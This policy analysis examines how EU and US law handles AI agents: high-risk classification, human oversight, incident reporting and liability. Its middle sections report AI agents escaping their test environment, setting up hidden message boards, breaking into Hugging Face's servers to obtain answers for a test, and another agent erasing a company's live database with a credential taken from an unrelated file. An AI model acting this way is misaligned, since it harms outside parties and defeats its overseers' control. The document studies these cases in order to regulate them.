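|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the new bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
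| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

A system already in use when the high-risk rules begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems have a separate deadline, shown in the table. The exemption suits machines that stay the same for years, but companies often change an agent's model, instructions or tools. How long many agents stay exempt will depend on whether such changes count as "significant". For example, an employer that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 has an incentive to argue that replacing the agent's model the following spring was routine maintenance.

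### A recruitment agent built from three companies' products

Suppose a hotel chain expects 2,000 applications for 40 jobs and builds an agent to handle them. The agent uses one company's general-purpose model, another's orchestration layer and a third's sub-agent, which scores each applicant. The agent ranks the applicants, emails invitations to the top 100 and drafts rejections for the rest. The chain puts it into use under its own name in 2028, after the high-risk rules begin.

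This system is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that keeping a recruiter formally in charge doesn't change this if the scores heavily influence who advances. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply either, because scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling. According to Mayer Brown, a separate tool that only looked for discriminatory wording in a job advert would not be high-risk.

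The hotel chain is the provider of the complete agent, though many employers would not expect this because they think of themselves as customers. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the European Commission confirms that this covers systems built in-house for the organisation's own use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives an agent that sifts CVs as an example of how an organisation can become a provider. The chain is also the deployer, because it uses the agent in its work. As a provider, it must manage risks, document the system and assess its conformity, and as a deployer it must monitor the system and inform applicants.

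As the provider of a general-purpose model, the model's developer has to give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties, but it isn't the provider of the recruitment agent. The screening company is the provider of a high-risk system because it sells its sub-agent for screening applicants. The orchestration company supplies a component if it sells software that only passes messages. The draft guidelines could make it the provider of a high-risk system too if it sells a complete agent with a model inside and advertises it for any business task.

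### What Article 25 shifts

In this example, the chain is a provider because it built the system. Article 25 covers companies that become providers of systems they did not build. If the chain bought a general office agent and told it to rank applicants, the chain would change the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would also become the provider if it put its own brand on the screening company's product or substantially modified it. If the chain bought a complete recruitment agent and used it as sold, it would only be a deployer.

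When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original seller is no longer the provider of that system but must help the customer. The Omnibus now specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The seller does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines give sellers of general agents a strong reason to write this exclusion. An employer who ignores it could therefore have all the duties of a provider and no right to the seller's help under this rule.

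Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. In April, Hacker and Holweg objected that legislators had removed general-purpose model developers from the duty to cooperate, which left new providers with requirements they could hardly meet, such as showing that the training data was suitable when another company had trained the model. They proposed extending the duty to model developers.

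The July amendments partly do this. Article 25(4) now names suppliers of AI models, and companies that breach either cooperation rule can face fines. But the hotel chain still has to negotiate the agreement, and a small employer has little bargaining power against a large model developer. Standard terms drafted by regulators would probably help more than a general duty to reach an agreement.

The division of roles also determines who enforces the rules. With some exceptions, under Article 75 as amended, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and its model. The hotel chain built its agent on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model. If the chain had bought a finished recruitment agent from the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise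 the seller and the national authority would supervise the chain's use of the agent. An investigator looking into why the agent rejected older applicants might need evidence from both the EU and national levels.

### Human oversight at machine speed

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The agent in the example might score all 2,000 applications in a few minutes, but a recruiter who spent five minutes checking each one would need about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work.

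Hacker and Holweg distinguish a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from a person "on the loop", who supervises the system as a whole. They see a tension between an agent's autonomy and Article 14. They derive a requirement for real-time monitoring from the deployer's duties in Article 26(5), but argue that it may become impractical when agents make many decisions quickly and in parallel. They expect software will have to do part of the monitoring.

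Article 14 can probably be met in recruitment, because it doesn't require a person to approve every step and the employer doesn't have to act at the agent's speed. The chain could let the agent score everyone at once but hold all invitations and rejections for a few days. During that time, recruiters could read a sample of applications at every score level, with the scores hidden, and compare their judgments with the agent's. They could also insert fictional applicants whose correct ranking they know. Showing a recruiter just the ranked list and an "approve" button would only appear to satisfy Article 14, since nobody can spot a good applicant in position 1,400 without reading the application.

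Oversight is much harder for an agent whose actions take effect immediately, such as one that balances an electricity grid, because delaying every action would defeat its purpose. People can set limits in advance, receive alerts and stop the agent, but they can't prevent a mistake that takes less than a second. Whether this is effective oversight depends on how much damage the agent can do before someone reacts, so the provider would have to limit its permissions as well as appoint a supervisor.

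Hacker and Holweg propose a mandatory review schedule for agents in high-risk uses. It would set minimum intervals between reviews, define what each review covers and require a written record of the results. This would be more useful than a general requirement for oversight, because an inspector could check whether the employer had followed it. The intervals should depend on the number of decisions as well as on time, since a weekly review is of little use if the agent rejects 10,000 people between reviews.

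### Whether to regulate the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer. Besides assigning tasks, this software manages the agents' shared memory, resolves conflicts between their results and decides when to ask a person. A fault in it can therefore affect every agent it directs. In the hotel example, the orchestration layer might drop the second page of each CV before passing it on. The agent would then treat applicants unfairly even though the model and the screening sub-agent worked as their makers intended.

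The paper considers a new legal category of "GPAI agents" for widely used agents and orchestrators, with duties similar to those for general-purpose models. Dealing with a common risk once, at the source, would be cheaper than leaving it to thousands of customers. The category would also cover agents that use small models or have no high-risk purpose. But the paper argues that the core of the risk usually comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden small companies. Laws on cybersecurity and product liability also cover part of the risk. On balance, it concludes that there is "no major urgency" for reform, although it opens by calling for a "fundamental shift in oversight."

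The experiments by Vaid and by Srinivasan and colleagues weaken the argument that the risk comes mainly from the model, because the same model often behaved worse in a team of agents than alone. A model's developer can't prevent such failures if it never sees how the team divides and checks its work. That is a reason to place some duties on whoever designs the orchestration, even if a new category would be premature.

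The Commission's position on agents is general and was not a reply to this paper. It describes its regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage" and says it will consider strategies for the risks of agents "if need be". It has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. The question remains open, and in the meantime this position sets no requirements for a company that sells orchestration software.

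### What guidance can fix and what needs new law

Guidance can explain the Act's terms but can't add duties. It could settle what counts as a substantial modification of an agent or a significant change in its design. The guidelines that the European Commission is preparing on Article 25 would be a natural place to do this. For instance, the Commission could state that adding a tool that lets an agent act on people's applications, instead of only reading them, is a substantial modification, while a routine model update that passes the original tests is not. Guidance could also set out a schedule for human oversight, as Hacker and Holweg suggest, but only an amendment would make it binding.

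Hacker and Holweg identify a problem that arises when a doctor uses a general-purpose agent for diagnosis. Under EU medical device law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intended, so the agent may not be one. They argue that the doctor's change of purpose should still make the agent a high-risk system under the AI Act. They would accept guidelines to this effect but prefer an amendment. That preference seems right, because a court could reject the guidelines after companies had relied on them for years.

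The Commission can close some gaps itself by changing the Act's annexes through a delegated act, a legal measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block. It can add high-risk uses to Annex III this way, but only within the eight existing areas. It could probably add further uses of agents in recruitment or critical infrastructure. A personal shopping agent with access to a bank account fits none of the areas, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to cover it.

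Requiring disclosure between agents would also take an amendment, because Article 50(1) covers only disclosure to natural persons. So would general safety duties for companies that orchestrate agents outside the high-risk uses, and any rule that applies when an agent receives new permissions rather than a new purpose. Guidance can therefore only partly answer Gardhouse and colleagues' objection that an agent's risk can rise while the duties attached to it stay the same. Hacker and Holweg doubt that a new category for agents is politically feasible now, because the EU is trying to simplify the Act. They want agents to feature prominently in its scheduled review instead.

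## Whether incident-reporting laws reached the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Laws that make companies report such events are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had them for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether any law required it to.

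### What happened between May and July 2026

Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the episode back to the training of such models in May. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a message for other agents, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant those signs were.

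On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July agents were online and exchanging messages again. The main test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on them began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July an agent gained a foothold in an application at Modal, a cloud provider. On 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several clusters.

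The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) said in an earlier statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and nobody was hurt. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading required more.

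Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and informed law enforcement, without yet knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

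Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network fell outside those dates.

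### Four categories in three American laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term the same way. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied to the July incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the shared definition with the facts of the incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm to people or property.

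| Category of critical safety incident | What happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but nobody was hurt |
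| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

So only the fourth category could apply, and it has three conditions that an incident must meet together.

The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have met it, because they got around OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But this could also be read as simply using every means available, and evidence published after their article points towards that reading. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep reports, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that at a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff did not describe concealment as the main problem. Some agents' written reasoning showed that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI had far too much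 of this text to find the relevant parts in time.

The incident probably meets the second condition. It took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest. Greater hacking ability adds to the risk of a catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which describes this incident well except for its scale. A regulator who wanted a report could have argued that agents able to do this to Hugging Face might soon be able to do it to a hospital network.

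*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says this is because the law is too narrow. The legislature had passed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener regards the narrower law as a mistake.

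The state's reading of the text is reasonable, but the text requires a company to decide whether its agents deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether it must report. This is the wrong order, because those are often the questions an investigation would answer. It also means that a developer that investigates less will find less to report.

Even a company that has to report an incident need not reveal much. Arnold and Llerena describe the required contents as little more than the date and a brief summary. To judge how worrying the Hugging Face incident was, an official would also need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August.

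Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Companies could send a short notice first and the details once they had dealt with the emergency. Agencies would have the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events, since some kinds will become routine. The narrow definitions in current law could then be kept for more burdensome disclosures. This proposal would suit agents better than current laws do, because the first signs of trouble with an agent are often odd behaviour and small intrusions rather than injuries.

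### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act has no billion-dollar threshold. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

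The difficulty is the definition. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes and criticises for its vague terms, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
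- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to systems, while Article 55 refers to models. This mismatch probably matters little here, because OpenAI's models and the tools and test software they were acting through together form a system. It would matter more if someone copied a model's weights, which can happen without any system malfunctioning.

It is harder to tell which of the four outcomes occurred, though harm to property is the obvious candidate. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents considers factors such as the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that this draft concerns Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk systems. It is therefore at most a guide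 to interpreting Article 55.

The case is uncertain under those criteria. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and replace its passwords, so that damage was not permanent. It could not undo the copying of its data, but lawyers can dispute whether copied data counts as damaged property. The incident might better fit the outcome concerning fundamental rights if the data included personal information, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. OpenAI describes the data the agents took only as limited private data.

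The Commission avoids much of this problem by reading the duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Under that reading, an intrusion into dozens of another company's servers is plainly reportable. The Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for such breaches, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five days, compared with fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole Code.

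But Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and neither a code nor the Commission's interpretation can add to the Act. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have a stronger case for the narrower definition. Amending Article 3(49) to list serious cybersecurity breaches would remove the doubt for everyone.

### Whether the duty covers an unreleased model

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it may not have been required to, because the model mainly responsible was never on the market.

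Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 55(1)(c), as Küsters reads it, applies only to providers of models already on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, and a "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market.

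Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reach the opposite conclusion about this incident, but warn that future ones may not be reportable. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's first statement contrasts Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already available. Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI was the provider of a marketed model that was involved in the incident, even though the model was running in an internal test. This argument would not apply if every agent had run on the pre-release model, and it would be strange for a duty to report a break-in to depend on which of the two models a company used in its test.

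Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory in order to gather data. This describes a planned trial, such as putting a diagnostic tool in a few clinics. It does not easily fit a test that arguably became "real-world" by accident, once its agents were on Hugging Face's servers.

Article 55(1)(b) gives some support to the Commission's broader view that these duties begin with the main training run. It requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if the duties began only at release. But this provision concerns risk assessment, and a duty to assess the risks of development does not automatically include a duty to report every incident during it.

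For the research model alone, Küsters's reading fits the wording of the Act better, although the Commission's better fits the Act's purpose. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify in the Code of Practice or in guidance how companies should report serious incidents during tests before release. That would help with companies willing to cooperate. But if Article 2(8) exempts these tests, guidance can't remove the exemption, and the Act itself would need a sentence requiring companies to report incidents that affect outsiders, whatever the model's status.

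### Incidents with less visible damage

Other incidents show how much the reach of these laws depends on the word "serious". On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

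A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it had reported the much graver attack on Hugging Face. There may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is right, but if the researchers are right, agents were attempting intrusions about two months before that attack. The AI Office would have to investigate to find out which account is correct, and it is less likely to do so under a rule that lets the company judge first whether an incident must be reported.

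In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this, while The Next Web, citing the Commission, wrote that it had. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline would apply. But a regulator might still want to hear about the wiki, because agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and in July the same kind of communication helped them attack Hugging Face.

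Another company, Anthropic, disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists access to a Medicare portal among incidents involving OpenAI's agents, but this is thin evidence, and one can't say whether a reporting duty applied without knowing what the agents did there. Gomez and colleagues' objection that laws assess incidents one at a time applies here, because each of the smaller events looks minor, but several together suggest a pattern that no single report would show.

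### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, without waiting for companies to file reports. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, and in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

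Virkkunen named three subjects: security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Security includes whether models run in environments they cannot leave. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

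By late November the Commission was asking the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under a working system of mandatory reporting, the Commission would already have known the number of incidents, but it was still asking four months after the Hugging Face incident.

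On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that basis, the Commission could act without proving that either company broke the reporting rule, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

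### Models in use only inside the company

The dispute over Article 2(8) is part of a wider problem with internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Lawmakers often tie duties to a model's release because they assume the public is safe until then. That assumption was more reasonable when a model only produced text for its developers to read, but an agent with tools can reach other people's computers on the first day of testing.

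Arnold and Llerena expect the problem to grow. Developers usually have more capable models than the public does, and may run these models with fewer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Developers also use them in research, which may widen the gap between internal and public models. A law that applies only from release therefore doesn't cover the period when a company has its most capable agents and knows least about them.

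The American laws do reach some internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under Illinois's law, developing a model can trigger some duties, according to 虎嗅网, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. The same article notes that assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits give regulators an indirect view of what happens before release. But risk assessments are a poor substitute for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a company's risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, the company has an incentive to do the assessment badly or not at all.

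The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that the duties for model developers should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential for serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to train a company's next product is arguably essential for serving customers, so the duties might still apply to it. But the preamble only helps to interpret the Act, and it probably could not override the research exemption.

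Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. The comparison is a good one because these investigations don't depend on whether the aircraft is on sale. It also suggests a narrower reform than regulating all research. Companies could still experiment freely, but they would have to report an experiment once it affected someone outside the company.

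Information also has to reach the people who can use it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing companies' internal assessments, and that a report about national security is of little use if it stays with a state agency in Illinois. The AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. An international agreement might go further and require governments to notify each other of incidents that cross borders.

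### Misalignment or corporate failure

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, dated 21 September 2026, to the incident. The panel treats the attack mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developer did not want. It recommends several layers of protection because neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly. It links the incident to the possibility of losing control of more advanced AI, but finds no reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are.

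In their reply, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents' harmful shortcuts were to be expected, because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and weak or unenforced rules. They object that phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the internal service that broke down in July) shift blame from the company to its software. They also warn against reading agents' messages as evidence of intentions, because a language model produces text that is plausible in its context. In their view, ordinary corporate liability is already sufficient grounds for action, without disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

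OpenAI's findings support much of this. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company lists difficult tasks without a safe way to give up among the causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A human manager could have stopped the tests in May.

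But the panel's reading depends on the behaviour being persistent and hard to predict, and, as the brief notes, it doesn't require agents to have humanlike minds. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board in July, and within days they had built another. OpenAI also found that attempts to tamper with test environments had become more frequent during training. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheating from their teammates, suggest that such behaviour can spread in a group that nobody designed to cheat. A careful company might have contained these agents, but it would have needed to know that agents behave this way.

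The two readings give lawmakers different priorities. If the problem is misalignment, regulators need every developer to report dangerous behaviour, even when it does no damage, because a tendency that appears in one company's model may appear in another's. They also need staff who can judge the technical evidence. If the problem is corporate failure, the law should concentrate on what managers did. A report would have to show who saw the warning signs in May, whom they told and why the tests resumed in July. The courts' ability to make companies pay would also matter more. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes one attempt to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct.

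Tucker and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by calling its product rogue. But liability can't replace reporting, because a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and outside researchers made the allegations about RubyGems public only four months after the events.

A reporting law could apply whenever an agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or leaves the environment in which its developer meant to keep it. A company can check both facts without deciding whether a model was deceptive or a manager careless. The second condition would have been met on 26 May, more than six weeks before agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. It might also produce many reports of trivial events, so companies could summarize minor events periodically, as Arnold and Llerena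 propose, and report immediately only when an outsider is affected or the same agents get out again.

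## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

A court can't order an AI agent to pay damages, so an injured party has to find a person or company to sue. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI systems as objects that can cause harm but can't be responsible for it. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who would be liable. Liability is fairly clear when an agent makes a promise to a customer, but much less clear when an agent harms a stranger and several companies' software was involved.

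### Promises and purchases

In agency law, a principal authorises someone else to act for them, and those acts bind the principal. A third party who wants to enforce a deal against the principal has to prove either actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission the principal gave. Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct gave the third party good reason to believe there was permission, even if the principal's private instructions were narrower.

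An AI agent doesn't strictly qualify as an agent in this sense, because a language model is not a legal person and can't consent to the role (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). But the facts look much the same, since someone configured the software, gave it credentials and presented it to the public. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat all AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

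Liability is harder to assign when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

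The man had not given the agent actual authority for a sponsorship, but the other side could have claimed apparent authority because he had let the agent negotiate for him. With a human assistant, a court could ask what assistants are normally allowed to agree to, but there is no such custom for software yet. Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" for contracts would help create one. Until then, Schneier's rule seems right for most deals, because only the deployer can limit an agent's spending.

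### Negligence

Someone harmed by an agent they never dealt with usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks these principles can handle the Hugging Face incident. A court would look at who deployed the agents, how they designed the test, and which safeguards were missing.

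Foreseeability is hard to establish because a developer can't predict every error an agent will make and a user can't predict every step it will take. In February 2026, according to Yao, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it blog freely and had not read the post. Perhaps nobody foresaw that post, but letting software publish unreviewed text about people is obviously risky. Some scholars want courts to judge whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between user and developer.

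Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that juries may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards rather than as a defence. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely by arguing that it acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the harm.

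But an agent may cause harm even when the company was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence, some victims of the remaining risk will bear their own losses. Vicarious liability could fill this gap, since it makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. HSF Kramer considers vicarious liability untested for AI agents.

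Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job for which the employer isn't liable. Yao also applies strict product liability to such cases. The comparison to an employee is imperfect because employees on a frolic pursue their own purposes. An agent is more likely to drift because of its design, instructions or permissions, and somebody was in charge of each of these.

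Causation can be just as hard to prove. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with a credential. It took an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the company's live database. PocketOS could blame the model's choice or Cursor's controls. Anthropic and Cursor could reply that PocketOS left the token in a file, or that the provider's token had overly broad permissions. If any one of these factors had been absent, the database might have survived.

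Courts can divide damages among several wrongdoers, but they need to know what each contributed to the harm. Yao would use the log of the interaction as the main evidence and look for the point where the agent left its authorised task. This is sensible, although the defendants will often hold the log.

### Who "accesses" a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, also lets some victims sue. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) analyses the first appeal ruling on how the Act applies to agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops for users. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

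On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to win this claim. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, so it held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It lifted the order against Perplexity, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that it left this ruling in place in September.

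The ruling is narrow. It depends on the browser's design, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. A court could rule differently on an agent that contacts other companies directly from its operator's servers, as OpenAI's agents did, but the victim would still have to show that somebody accessed the computer intentionally. HSF Kramer sees a similar problem in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whose offences depend on what a person knew and intended.

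### What the new EU product rules change

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. US law has not settled whether software counts as a product or a service, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and counts a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

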